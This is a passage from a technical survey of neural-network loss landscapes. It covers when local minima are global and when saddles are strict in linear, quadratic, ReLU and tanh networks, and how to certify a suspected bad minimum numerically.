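v βᵀKᵀQx, with β = (y₁x₁ + … + y_N x_N)/N.

The key matrix K and the query matrix Q each have r rows, and v is a number. The vector β is the direction of one gradient descent step from zero on the least-squares problem that the examples define.

The prediction depends on the weights only through A = vKᵀQ. If all entries of w and the d-dimensional inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the expected squared error is

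c‖A − I/c‖² + d − d/c, with c = 1 + (d + 1)/N.

The averaged task is therefore rank-constrained regression with the target I/c. For d = 4 and N = 20, the target is 0.8 times the identity. Predicting zero gives a loss of 4, and each additional unit of rank lowers the minimum loss by 0.8, until it reaches 0.8 at full rank.

If training adjusts KᵀQ as a single d × d matrix, the model is a two-layer linear network with one hidden unit. The network's inputs are the d² products of an entry of β and an entry of x. Its landscape is benign, even for a finite set of training sequences.

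With separate K and Q, the model has three factors and is only partially benign. For the expected loss above, every local minimum is global, but one saddle is non-strict. The proof has two cases:

- If v is not zero, K and Q form a two-layer linear network with squared loss. A critical point is then a global minimum or a strict saddle.
- If v = 0, changing K and Q does not affect the loss. The gradient with respect to A is −2I, so an arbitrarily small change to K and Q can make the derivative with respect to v nonzero. The point is therefore not a local minimum. If K or Q is nonzero, changing v together with the other matrix gives negative curvature. Only v = 0, K = 0, Q = 0 is a non-strict saddle.

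These conclusions still hold for correlated Gaussian inputs, which only rescale the rows and columns of A in the loss. They can fail when the layer is trained on a finite set of sequences and r is smaller than d. The loss is then a general quadratic function of a low-rank matrix, as in matrix sensing, and can have bad local minima unless the data satisfy a condition such as restricted isometry. The same problem arises if the layer can also use labels in its comparisons and inputs in its contributions, because its prediction is then linear in a larger matrix that must have rank one. This argument does not apply with softmax, because the prediction is not linear in any product of the weights.

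## Nonlinear networks for which the properties have been proved

When a network has nonlinear activation functions, its output usually doesn't depend on the weights through a single matrix, and most of the earlier proofs fail. The remaining positive results are weaker for networks that are less similar to matrix factorisation.

### Quadratic activations

The closest case is a two-layer network whose activation function squares its input. With d inputs, k hidden units and output weights v₁, …, v_k, it computes

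f(x) = v₁(w₁ᵀx)² + … + v_k(w_kᵀx)² = xᵀMx, with M = Wᵀ diag(v) W,

where w_j is the j-th row of W. The output is nonlinear in x but linear in M. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (2017) therefore treats training as matrix sensing, with xxᵀ as the measurement matrix. With one hidden unit and v₁ = 1, the problem is phase retrieval.

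Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, fix all output weights at 1, so M = WᵀW, which has rank at most k and no negative eigenvalues. They prove that, with weight decay on W, the landscape is benign if k ≥ d, for any training data and any twice-differentiable convex loss.

The proof can follow the pattern of the two-layer linear case. Let S be the gradient of the loss with respect to M. The loss includes the weight decay term, which is linear in M because ‖W‖² is the trace of WᵀW. The gradient with respect to W is 2WS, so WS = 0 at a critical point.

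- If W has rank d, then WS = 0 implies S = 0. Since the loss is convex in M, the point is a global minimum.
- If W has a lower rank, the condition k ≥ d guarantees an idle combination of hidden units. As in the section on weight decay, a small change along it adds only a second-order term to M, here t²bbᵀ for any chosen vector b, so the loss changes by about t²bᵀSb. At a second-order critical point, bᵀSb is therefore never negative. It follows that ⟨S, M′⟩ ≥ 0 for every matrix M′ without negative eigenvalues, while ⟨S, M⟩ = 0. By convexity, no such M′ has a lower loss than M.

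If k is smaller than d, all k units can be in use while S still has a negative eigenvalue. Take two inputs and four training examples:

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 |
| (1, −1) | 1.5 |

The matrix M = diag(1, 0.5) fits the training data exactly, but it has rank two. With one hidden unit, the lowest squared error is 0.42, at w ≈ (1.15, 0), and there is a bad local minimum with error 1.67 at w ≈ (0, 1.08). Changing the first weight there from 0 to a small s improves the diagonal of M, which lowers the error by 3.33s², but it also makes the off-diagonal entries nonzero, which raises the error by 9.33s². A second hidden unit with weights (s, 0) improves the diagonal and leaves the off-diagonal entries at zero, so the same point becomes a strict saddle.

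Du and Lee also prove a theorem for networks with fewer hidden units than inputs. It requires k(k + 1)/2 > n, where n is the number of training examples. The proof uses the same counting argument as the theorem on low-rank adapters in the previous section. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, which have 784 pixels each, 346 hidden units are enough. However, the theorem applies to an altered loss with an extra term ⟨C, WᵀW⟩, where C is a small random matrix without negative eigenvalues. The global minima of the altered loss are nearly optimal for the original one, but the original loss may still have bad local minima.

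With all output weights equal to 1, the network cannot produce negative outputs, so a global minimum may fit the data badly. Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017), in *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, avoid this by fixing at least d positive and at least d negative output weights, which requires k ≥ 2d. They prove that the squared loss then has a benign landscape for any data. If the weight vectors of the positive units or those of the negative units have rank d, a zero gradient again implies S = 0. Otherwise each group has an idle combination. The idle combination of positive units rules out negative eigenvalues of S, and that of negative units rules out positive ones, so S = 0.

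For almost all inputs, S = 0 also means that every training error is zero, provided n is between d and a constant times d², because the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ are then linearly independent. This holds for any labels.

In the experiments, networks much narrower than the theorem requires often reached a global minimum. With 20 inputs and 100 examples, the theorem requires 40 hidden units, but a fitted curve showed that with about 5.5 there was a 50% chance that every random start reached a global minimum. Networks of that width had roughly as many weights as there were examples. The experiments show where gradient descent usually ends, but they cannot rule out bad minima that it rarely reaches.

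Both papers fix the output weights in their landscape theorems, and training those weights too can create bad local minima. Suppose a network has one input and one hidden unit, with incoming weight w and output weight v, and trains both weights on a single example with input 1 and target 1. The loss is ½(vw² − 1)², which equals ½ at v = −1 and w = 0. For all nearby weights the output is zero or negative, so the loss is at least ½ and the point is a bad local minimum. The same happens with more hidden units when all the output weights are negative and all the incoming weights are zero.

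### Parallel subnetworks with one switched off

In *Global Optimality in Tensor Factorization, Deep Learning, and Beyond*, Haeffele and Vidal (2015) extend the idle-unit argument beyond squaring to networks that add up the outputs of several subnetworks with the same architecture but separate weights. They require each subnetwork to be positively homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a number c ≥ 0 multiplies its output by cᵖ for some fixed degree p. A ReLU unit, which outputs max(z, 0), meets this requirement, and so do max-pooling and linear layers. A ReLU subnetwork without biases has degree equal to its depth.

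Let φ(X) be the outputs of a subnetwork with weights X on all the training data, and let Φ be the sum of φ(X₁), …, φ(X_r). The objective is

ℓ(Φ) + λ[g(X₁) + … + g(X_r)],

where ℓ is convex and differentiable and the penalty g is nonnegative and has the same degree p as φ. The theorem states that a local minimum is global if all the weights of at least one subnetwork are zero. The proof is short. Let G be the gradient of ℓ at Φ.

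1. Rescaling one subnetwork cannot lower the objective at a local minimum, so ⟨G, φ(Xᵢ)⟩ = −λg(Xᵢ) for each i.
2. Giving the inactive subnetwork the weights εZ changes the objective by about εᵖ[⟨G, φ(Z)⟩ + λg(Z)]. The bracket is therefore at least zero for every Z.
3. By convexity, any other network, with subnetworks Z₁, …, Z_s, has an objective of at least ℓ(Φ) − ⟨G, Φ⟩ plus the sum of the brackets for Z₁, …, Z_s. By step 2 this is at least ℓ(Φ) − ⟨G, Φ⟩, which by step 1 equals the objective at the local minimum.

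The number s is arbitrary, so adding more subnetworks would not help either.

For two-layer ReLU networks, ordinary weight decay has the right degree, since φ and g both have degree 2. For deeper subnetworks its degree is too low, so the theorem does not cover deep linear networks with weight decay. In those networks, the point where all weights are zero can be a bad local minimum even though every subnetwork is inactive. With three layers, the theorem requires a cubic penalty, such as the product of the three layers' norms.

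The theorem provides a test for a given local minimum. It does not rule out bad local minima at which every subnetwork is active, and it does not cover saddles. It also provides little information about standard architectures. Haeffele and Vidal note that a typical image network counts as a single subnetwork, which is inactive only if all its weights are zero.

Their second theorem drops the condition on the local minimum but needs more subnetworks than there are training outputs. For 10,000 examples with ten outputs each, that means over 100,000 subnetworks. From any starting point, there is then a path to a global minimum along which the objective never rises. With so many subnetworks, the vectors φ(Xᵢ) are linearly dependent, so some subnetworks can grow while others shrink, without changing the total output or increasing the penalty, until one reaches zero. From there, the first theorem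 applies.

### Very wide layers and bad valleys

A similar argument works for two-layer networks with almost any activation function if the hidden layer has at least as many units as training examples. Let Φ now be the n × k matrix whose columns are the hidden units' activations on the n examples, so a network with one output computes Φv. With squared loss, the derivative with respect to v is Φᵀr, where r contains the training errors. If Φ has rank n, a zero derivative implies r = 0. So Φ has rank below n at every critical point with nonzero error.

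Nguyen and Hein applied this idea to deep networks in 2017. In *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026) describe a theorem of this type, which states that almost all local minima are global. Its conditions include squared loss, distinct inputs, a strictly monotone analytic activation, one sufficiently wide hidden layer and later layers that do not widen again. Du and Lee say that a layer with more units than there are training examples is unrealistic for commonly used networks.

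A result that holds for almost all hidden weights does not rule out bad local minima. If the network has biases and an activation such as tanh, and the inputs are distinct, the hidden weights for which Φ has rank below n form a set of zero volume. All the bad local minima could lie in that set.

A different conclusion holds without exceptions. Consider all weights with a loss of at most c. This set may consist of several connected pieces, or valleys, and a valley is bad if the loss inside it cannot get arbitrarily close to the global minimum value. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna studied such "spurious valleys" in two-layer networks in 2019. For squared loss and k ≥ n, the following path shows that there are none, provided the activation is continuous and some choice of hidden weights gives Φ rank n:

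1. If Φ has a rank below n, its columns are linearly dependent, so Φa = 0 for some nonzero vector a. Moving v along a leaves the outputs unchanged and can bring one output weight v_j with a_j ≠ 0 to zero.
2. Unit j now has no effect on the output, so its incoming weights can change freely. Its old column was a combination of the others, so replacing it with a column outside their span raises the rank by one.
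3. After enough repetitions, Φ has rank n. The loss has not changed so far. Now v can move in a straight line to values that fit every target, and the loss falls all the way to zero.

Having no bad valley is a weaker property than having no bad local minima, because the path to lower loss may begin with a flat stretch. The loss ½(vw² − 1)² from the quadratic network has k = n = 1, so it has no bad valley. From the bad local minimum at v = −1 and w = 0, v can rise to 1 while the loss stays at ½, and then w can rise to 1 while the loss falls to zero. Gradient descent does not follow this path, because the gradient is zero on the flat part. Gradient flow from v = −1 and w = 0.1 converges to a bad local minimum at v ≈ −0.997 and w = 0.

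Li, Ding and Sun proved a related result for deep networks with any continuous activation and at least as many units in the last hidden layer as training examples. In these networks, no bad local minimum has a strictly lower loss than all the weights around it. Every bad local minimum therefore has other weights with the same loss arbitrarily close to it, as in the example.

The result of Du and Lee for the altered loss implies that the original loss has no bad valleys if k(k + 1)/2 > n. With weight decay, the set of weights with loss below any given value is bounded, so higher loss would surround a bad valley. A small enough random term could not remove the valley, so the altered loss would have a bad local minimum, which their result rules out.

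### Solving the output layer exactly

The path above has to adjust the output weights before it can use the hidden ones. Variable projection removes this step. For given hidden weights θ, it computes the best output weights by least squares, so training has to adjust only θ. The remaining loss is

G(θ) = ½‖y − P_θ y‖²,

where y contains the n targets and P_θ projects onto the span of the p feature columns, the activations of the last hidden layer.

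Dus (2026), in *Grassmannian Geometry and Global Convergence of Variable Projection for Neural Networks*, first treats the span as the variable and allows any p-dimensional subspace. Let r be the part of y outside the subspace and c the coordinates of the part inside it. The gradient is −rcᵀ, which is zero only if r = 0 or c = 0. If r = 0, the fit is perfect. If c = 0, the subspace is orthogonal to y and the loss is at its maximum, with negative curvature in the directions that tilt the subspace towards y. Both properties therefore hold for subspaces.

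A neural network's features can span only some subspaces. Dus states that every local minimum is still global if the derivatives of the features cover every direction outside their span, though the maxima may lose their negative curvature. The proof has a gap because it treats the features' derivatives separately, while the gradient of G contains only their sum, weighted by the output weights, and the terms can cancel. For example, take the target (1, 1, 1) and the features (1, 0, θ) and (0, 1, −θ − 2θ²). At θ = 0 the derivatives supply the missing direction, but this point is a local minimum with a loss of 0.5, and the loss at θ = 1 is about 0.41.

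Such cancellation is impossible if each feature has its own weights, as in a two-layer network. Suppose that the features are linearly independent, their derivatives cover the missing directions and r is not zero. Changing the weights of some unit j then moves its feature in a direction that is not orthogonal to r. If the unit's output weight is nonzero, this changes the loss to first order, so the point is not critical. If the output weight is zero, changing it as well lowers G at second order, because the moved feature can fit part of r. Both properties therefore hold. The condition on the derivatives requires at least as many weights as training examples, which is a much weaker requirement than one hidden unit per example.

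The features may also become linearly dependent during training, which makes G jump. With the target (0, 1) and the features (1, 0) and (1, s), the loss is 0 for every s ≠ 0 but ½ at s = 0. As s approaches zero, the output weights −1/s and 1/s grow without bound. Dus smooths the projection with a small positive constant to remove these jumps.

### ReLU networks with slightly more weights than examples

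Counting weights instead of hidden units also helps with ReLU networks. In a two-layer ReLU network with fixed, nonzero output weights, the outputs are linear in the hidden weights as long as the activation pattern (which hidden units are active on which training examples) stays the same. The squared loss is therefore convex within the region for each pattern. If the n × kd matrix of output derivatives has rank n, a critical point inside that region must have zero error. Rank n requires kd ≥ n, so the network needs at least n hidden weights, but not n hidden units.

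Some patterns always fail the rank condition. With a single training example, only the pattern in which every hidden unit is inactive does so. With k hidden units, this is one of 2ᵏ patterns, or one in 1,024 when k is ten. Failures are also rare for larger data sets. Karhadkar and colleagues proved in 2023 that in mildly overparametrised ReLU networks, most activation patterns, by number and by volume, correspond to regions without bad local minima.

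This result applies only to typical regions of the landscape. The rank argument does not cover minima on the boundary between two regions, where the loss has a kink. A region without bad minima may not contain a global minimum either. The region where training ends is not chosen at random, so it could still be one of the exceptions.

### Two ReLU neurons with Gaussian inputs

Averaging over infinitely many Gaussian inputs smooths out the kinks in a ReLU network's loss. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to classify every critical point of a small network. The network computes max(w₁ᵀx, 0) + max(w₂ᵀx, 0), and a teacher network of the same form generates the targets. The teacher's weights v₁ and v₂ are unit vectors at most 90 degrees apart.

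If w₁ and w₂ are both nonzero, a critical point is either a global minimum, where the two neurons match the teacher's in some order, or a strict saddle. The saddles come in four families:

- Both neurons point along the bisector of v₁ and v₂, and their lengths have a fixed sum.
- Both point the opposite way, with a smaller fixed sum.
- One points along the bisector and the other the opposite way.
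- Both lie outside the plane of v₁ and v₂, as mirror images of each other, which requires at least three inputs.

At the first kind of saddle, the two student neurons together compute the same function as a single neuron. When the teacher neurons are perpendicular, the student neurons' lengths add up to about 1.51 and the loss is 0.089, compared with 0.659 when both student weights are zero. If the student neurons have equal lengths, the most negative Hessian eigenvalue is about −0.60, and its eigenvector moves one neuron towards v₁ and the other towards v₂.

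The theorem excludes zero weights because the loss is not differentiable there, but there are no bad local minima there either. If w₁ = 0 and w₂ ≠ 0, we can give the first neuron a small weight pointing exactly opposite to w₂. The two neurons are then never active at the same time, so they do not interfere. The first neuron still overlaps with the teacher, because v₁ and v₂ cannot both point along w₂, so the loss falls in proportion to the length of the small weight. If both weights are zero, a small neuron in any direction lowers the loss. So the loss has no bad local minima anywhere, as Yuandong Tian conjectured in 2017, at least for angles up to 90 degrees.

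Li and colleagues also prove that gradient flow recovers the teacher from almost every starting point. From small, roughly balanced weights, both neurons typically turn towards the bisector first, approach the saddle and then separate. In experiments with a fixed starting scale, the time until the neurons separated grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

The result applies to networks with two neurons and fixed output weights, trained on infinitely many Gaussian inputs. It does not extend to all larger networks of this kind, since some with six or more neurons have bad local minima. The next section describes these minima.

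### Infinitely wide networks

In the limit of infinitely many hidden units, a two-layer network corresponds to a probability distribution over units, each with output weights w and incoming weights θ. The network's output is linear in this distribution, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in the distribution. As in Haeffele and Vidal's proof, the network is then optimal if adding a small amount of any unit would not lower the loss to first order.

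Earlier convergence theorems for this limit mainly covered positively homogeneous activations such as ReLU, and bounded activations such as the sigmoid in networks with a single output. Petit and colleagues extend them to networks with several outputs and to common activations such as GELU and SiLU, which behave like ReLU only for large inputs. They prove that if gradient flow converges in the Wasserstein-2 distance between distributions, it converges to a global minimum. The initial distribution must cover the whole parameter space, as a Gaussian does, and some cases need further conditions on the activation or on the distribution to which the flow converges.

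Suppose that the flow converges to a distribution that is not optimal. Then adding more of some unit would lower the loss. The effect of a unit on the loss is linear in its output weights, so gradient flow keeps increasing the output weights of such units. But θ also changes, so a unit might drift to a place where it is no longer useful. Petit and colleagues construct "escape regions" of units that stay useful. Because the initial distribution covers everything, some units always start in such a region. Their output weights grow without bound, which contradicts the assumption that the flow converges.

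This result is weaker than a landscape theorem because it allows bad critical points to exist and proves only that training from a sufficiently varied start cannot converge to them. It does not prove that training converges, and it gives no width at which a finite network would behave like the limit.

The theorem also applies to a single softmax attention layer with infinitely many heads, which the linear theory could not cover. The parametrisation matters here too, because a version with separate key and query matrices K and Q need not satisfy the growth conditions of Petit and colleagues. They therefore train the product KᵀQ as one matrix.

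## Nonlinear networks for which the properties fail, and how to confirm a failure

Outside the special cases of the previous section, bad local minima are easy to construct, and for ReLU networks they exist on almost every data set. The basic method is to put the hidden units where the activation function is straight or bends in only one direction. Small weight changes then cannot produce the shape needed to fit the data.

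### A ReLU network that acts like linear regression

*Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* gives an example with three training examples:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Target |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 |
| (½, ½) | 1 |

The last input is midway between the other two, so a linear model with an intercept must predict the average of its predictions for those two. Its best fit predicts ⅓ for all three examples, with loss ½(1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9) = ⅓.

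A ReLU network with two hidden units and biases can copy this fit. Let all incoming weights be zero, the hidden biases 4/3 and 1, the output weights 1 and 0, and the output bias −1. The network then outputs 4/3 − 1 = ⅓ for every input. Both hidden units are active on all three examples, and they stay active if the weights change slightly. An active ReLU unit passes on its input unchanged, so every nearby network acts on these examples as a linear model with an intercept. None of them has a loss below ⅓, which makes the point a local minimum. It is a bad one, because the same network can also compute

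1 − max(x₁ − x₂, 0) − max(x₂ − x₁, 0),

which fits all three targets exactly.

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie prove that a local minimum that is not global exists whenever the network has one output and at least two hidden units, the inputs are distinct, and no linear model fits the targets exactly. The activation can be any function with one slope for positive inputs and a different slope for negative inputs, even 1.001 and 1. To construct the minimum, they raise the hidden biases until every hidden unit receives a positive input on every example, and choose the weights so that the network's output matches the linear least-squares fit.

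To find a better fit, they sort the examples by their least-squares predictions and cut the list between two different predictions, where the errors below the cut do not sum to zero. Because the model has an intercept, the errors above the cut have the opposite sum. Two hidden units that switch on or off at the cut can raise the predictions on one side and lower them on the other by the same small amount, which reduces the loss to first order if the correct side is raised. When no suitable cut exists, as in the example above, where all predictions are equal, the proof needs a longer argument.

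Widening the hidden layer does not remove these minima, since any number of extra units can be active on all the examples. Very wide networks can still have no bad valleys, because the minima are flat and a path of constant loss can lead away from them.

### Smooth activations

A function such as tanh has no straight segments, but its curvature can trap a network in the same way. The three inputs in the table lie on a line, along which t = x₁ − x₂ takes the values 1, −1 and 0. One example is a network with any number of tanh units that have zero incoming weights, hidden biases of −1 and positive output weights, with the output bias set so that the network outputs ⅓.

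Since tanh is convex for negative arguments, every network with nearby weights computes a convex function f of t between −1 and 1. Its loss is

⅓ + ⅓[f(1) + f(−1) − 2f(0)] + half the squared distance of its three outputs from ⅓.

Convexity makes the bracket nonnegative, so no nearby network has a loss below ⅓. The targets require a function that bends the other way. Two tanh units can fit all three examples with a suitable multiple of tanh(t + 1) − tanh(t − 1) plus a constant. The bad minimum exists at every width, even widths far larger than the number of examples.

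In *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019), Ding, Li and Sun show that with three or more training examples, networks with almost any nonlinear activation have bad local minima for some targets. They also prove that for sigmoid networks with at least as many hidden units as examples, and for generic inputs, the set of targets that produce bad minima has positive volume. These minima therefore do not depend on a finely tuned choice of targets.

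### ReLU students that cannot match their teacher

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, tested whether these problems disappear when the data are well behaved and a network of the same size generated the targets. They used larger versions of the previous section's two-neuron student and teacher, again with output weights fixed at 1 and infinitely many Gaussian inputs. The teacher has k ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors of length one, and the student has n neurons.

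The table gives, for each pair of sizes up to 20, the share of 1,000 gradient descent runs from random starts that ended at a proven bad local minimum.

| Teacher neurons k | Student with k neurons | Student with k + 1 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With fewer than six neurons, gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum. With two or more extra student neurons, no run ended at a bad minimum, although the size limit left few or no such students to test for the largest teachers. The bad minima also exist when the inputs have more dimensions than the teacher has neurons, and for almost all randomly chosen teachers if the dimension is high enough.

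At the bad minimum for k = 6, five student neurons each almost match a different teacher neuron, with a component of 0.99 in its direction, but each also has a component of 0.31 along the sixth teacher neuron. The last student neuron points away from the sixth teacher neuron, with a component of −0.60. Together, the five neurons approximate the sixth teacher neuron's contribution to the output, and the last student neuron corrects part of the resulting error.

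The loss there is 0.025. The best linear model with an intercept has a loss of about 0.27, so the student has learned most of the nonlinear part of the teacher. With 20 neurons, the average loss at the bad minima was 0.033, compared with 0.91 for the best linear model.

### Why one more neuron can help

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, investigated why extra neurons help so much. They split one student neuron w into two, αw and (1 − α)w, with α between 0 and 1. The network still computes the same function and the point is still critical, but the two neurons can now move in opposite directions. If the student has at most k neurons and the lengths of its weight vectors add up to at most k, splitting a suitable neuron turns any bad local minimum into a saddle.

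They could not prove that every bad minimum satisfies the condition on the lengths, so they checked it numerically. For each size from 6 to 100, they ran gradient descent 500 times from standard random starts and 100 times from very large weights. Every minimum they found satisfied the condition, and splitting any of its neurons would have produced a saddle. However, the last column of the table shows that the wider network sometimes has new bad minima that do not come from splitting.

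When the student and teacher have the same size, the loss is strongly convex near every global minimum. If the student has even one extra neuron, every neighbourhood of a global minimum where the loss is differentiable contains points with negative curvature.

### Copied neurons and plateaus

In *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Ding, Li and Sun (2026) analyze every point that copying a neuron can produce in a network with smooth activations. Suppose a network that trains both layers is at a critical point, and two copies replace a hidden unit with incoming weights w and output weight v. Both copies have incoming weights w, and their output weights are λv and (1 − λ)v. The function does not change, and each value of λ gives a critical point of the wider network. These critical points form a line, and each additional copy adds a dimension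 to the set.

The type of these points depends on the matrix

H = v · Σᵢ eᵢ σ″(wᵀxᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

which Ding and colleagues call the inner Hessian. Here σ is the activation function and eᵢ is the output minus the target on example i. Suppose the incoming weights of the two copies change by (1 − λ)δ and −λδ. The first-order effects on the output cancel, and to second order the loss changes by

½λ(1 − λ) δᵀHδ.

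If the original point is a local minimum with nonzero loss, there are three main cases:

- If all eigenvalues of H are positive, the points with λ between 0 and 1 are local minima and all others are saddles.
- If all eigenvalues are negative, the points with λ below 0 or above 1 are local minima and all others are saddles.
- If H has both positive and negative eigenvalues, every point on the line is a saddle.

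Copying a neuron at a saddle always gives saddles. It therefore never creates a local minimum from a point that was not one already.

Strictness fails at λ = 0 and λ = 1, where one copy has zero output weight and the formula gives zero curvature. The Hessian has no negative eigenvalue at these points. If H is not zero, the loss falls only at third order, when that copy's incoming and output weights change together. In the first two cases, these non-strict saddles separate a stretch of local minima from a stretch of strict saddles.

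Whether widening helps therefore depends on the sign of a curvature. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) gives an example in which widening does not help. The teacher is a ReLU network with three neurons of equal size in the plane, at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°, and the student has a bad local minimum with any number of neurons from three upwards. At the three-neuron minimum, the curvature for one student neuron is positive, so splitting that neuron into any number of neurons with the same direction preserves the minimum. The proof assistant Lean has checked the result.

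Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, connect copied neurons with slow training in a network of two tanh units that learns from noisy data generated by one such unit. If the two units start with identical weights, they stay identical, and the network trains as if it had a single unit. Such starts have zero volume, but training from other starts can pass close to the resulting plateau and slow down there. According to the paper, almost every run then ends at the best fit to the noisy data. The paper proves that this fit is essentially unique but does not rule out other local minima, so the claim about where training ends rests on experiments.

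### Two ReLU units and a linear target

Non-strict saddles also occur without copying. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, train the network

v₁ max(w₁ᵀx, 0) − v₂ max(w₂ᵀx, 0), with v₁ and v₂ positive,

to match the linear function aᵀx on Gaussian inputs. At a global minimum, v₁w₁ = a and v₂w₂ = −a, so one unit handles the inputs with positive targets and the other those with negative targets. All other critical points have

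v₁w₁ = (c + 1)a and v₂w₂ = ca,

where c is any number above 0 or below −1.

If c is positive, both units are active only when aᵀx is positive, and their difference is then aᵀx whatever c is. On the other half of the inputs, the network wrongly outputs zero, but both units are inactive there and receive no gradient. If a has length one, the loss is ¼ for every such c, compared with ½ when the network always outputs zero.

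These points are saddles if there are at least two inputs. Shifting v₁w₁ and v₂w₂ by the same small vector perpendicular to a makes the two units switch on at slightly different places, which lowers the loss at third order. For c = 1, a shift of 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.000013. With a single input there is no perpendicular direction, and the points are bad local minima.

### Polynomial networks

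In *Beyond Overparameterization*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of failure in two-layer networks whose activation is the fourth power. The teacher network computes ½x₁⁴ + ½x₃⁴. They fix the length of each hidden unit's incoming weight vector at 1 and the sum of the output weights at 1.

At the bad local minimum, the student computes ½x₂⁴ + ½x₃⁴, so one unit has learned the wrong input. Four training examples are chosen to give errors of ½, ½, −½ and −½, with gradients that cancel. In five more examples, x₁ and x₂ have equal size, so the student fits them perfectly. Any small change in the weights spoils the fit on at least one of these five, and repeating them often enough makes every eigenvalue of the Hessian positive.

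The non-strict saddle needs only two examples, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The student computes ½x₁⁴ + ½x₂⁴, which fits the first example and outputs 0 on the second, where the target is ½. If the second hidden unit turns towards x₃, so that its weight on x₃ becomes t, the loss is

1/16 − t⁴/8 + t⁸/16.

At t = 0.1, the loss has fallen by about 0.0000125. It cannot fall at second or third order in any direction. Tang and colleagues chose both data sets to cause difficulty, so the examples show that these failures are possible, but not that they are common.

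### Confirming a suspected bad minimum

A run that stops at a high loss may have reached a bad minimum, a saddle or just a very flat slope. Safran and Shamir could not solve the gradient equations exactly, so they proved that a true local minimum lies very close to the point where gradient descent stopped. Their method, extended to networks with symmetries, has five steps:

1. **Remove the symmetry directions.** In a ReLU network that trains both layers, each unit's incoming and outgoing weights can offset each other, like neighbouring layers of a linear network, which gives the Hessian zero eigenvalues at a critical point. Fixing the length of each unit's incoming weights removes these directions, and a local minimum under this restriction is also one without it. Swapping two neurons is a symmetry too, but it does not create a flat direction.
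2. **Bound the gradient.** Let ε be an upper bound on its length at the candidate point.
3. **Bound the curvature.** Let λ > 0 be a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the point, and let B be an upper bound on the size of the third derivatives in a ball around it. The ball must not contain any point where the loss has a kink.
4. **Compare the centre with a small sphere.** At distance t from the candidate, the loss is higher than at the centre by at least −εt + ½λt² − Bt³/6. If this is positive at some distance r inside the ball, the loss is higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r than at its centre. The lowest point within the sphere is then a local minimum.
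5. **Exhibit a better point.** Find weights whose loss is below anything possible within the sphere. For a student network, copying the teacher gives zero loss.

Step 4 works if ε is at most 0.36λ²/B and the resulting radius, about 2.1ε/λ when ε is tiny, fits inside the ball from step 3. So the gradient has to be small compared with the square of the curvature. For the minimum with k = 6, the smallest eigenvalue is at least 0.004699, and the true minimum is within 1.12 × 10⁻⁷ of the computed point. The loss at the computed point is 0.025, and it cannot fall to zero over such a short distance.

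The eigenvalue bound has to allow for rounding errors. Safran and Shamir computed the eigenvalues in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which gives a matrix UDUᵀ close to the Hessian, with the approximate eigenvalues on the diagonal of D. Using arithmetic with guaranteed precision, they then bounded the distance between this matrix and the true Hessian, and the error from U not being exactly orthogonal. By Weyl's inequality, each eigenvalue of the Hessian differs from its approximation by at most the sum of these two bounds. Subtracting that sum from the smallest approximate eigenvalue gives a lower bound on the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue.

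*Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* uses a related test. It shows that the loss is strongly convex throughout a box around a candidate point with rational coordinates. If the gradient at the centre is also small enough, the box contains exactly one local minimum.

Neither test can confirm every bad minimum. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes that large networks often have high-dimensional sets of minima. The Hessian may therefore still have zero eigenvalues after step 1, which would leave it inconclusive. The ReLU and tanh minima at the start of this section are flat in this way. The proof that they are minima directly bounds the loss of every nearby network.

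### Searches that stop where the gradient is not zero

Some search methods can find saddles as well as minima, but their results also need checking, because the search can stop at a point that is not critical. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) examines methods that minimise ½‖∇F‖², half the squared length of the gradient, and related versions of Newton's method. The gradient of ½‖∇F‖² is the Hessian multiplied by ∇F. This product is zero at every critical point, but it is also zero at points where ∇F is nonzero and the Hessian sends it to zero. Frye and colleagues call this second kind of point gradient-flat. The search can stop there, even though a small step along −∇F would still lower the loss at a nearly constant rate.

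Their example is the function

¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40,

which has a single critical point, at (−3, 0). At (√2, 0), the second derivative in x is zero and the slope is about 3.3. A Newton-type search ends there from many starting points, although ordinary gradient descent would carry on downhill.

Frye and colleagues tested the search on a linear autoencoder, whose critical points have known formulas. The points it found had the correct relation between the loss and the share of negative eigenvalues when the squared gradient norm was below 10⁻¹⁰, but the relation was far from correct when they stopped the search at 0.01. They then replaced the identity activation with Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, and kept the same data and layer sizes. None of these runs showed the sudden acceleration that Newton's method has near a true critical point, and the final gradients were many orders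 of magnitude larger than in the linear network.

Frye and colleagues found a very similar relation between loss and negative eigenvalues in gradient-flat regions, which need not contain any critical points. The earlier searches by Dauphin and colleagues may have found such regions too, which weakens their numerical evidence for the saddle-point hypothesis. A report of a critical point should therefore give the final gradient norm and show that it was still falling rapidly towards zero.

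### Consequences for real training

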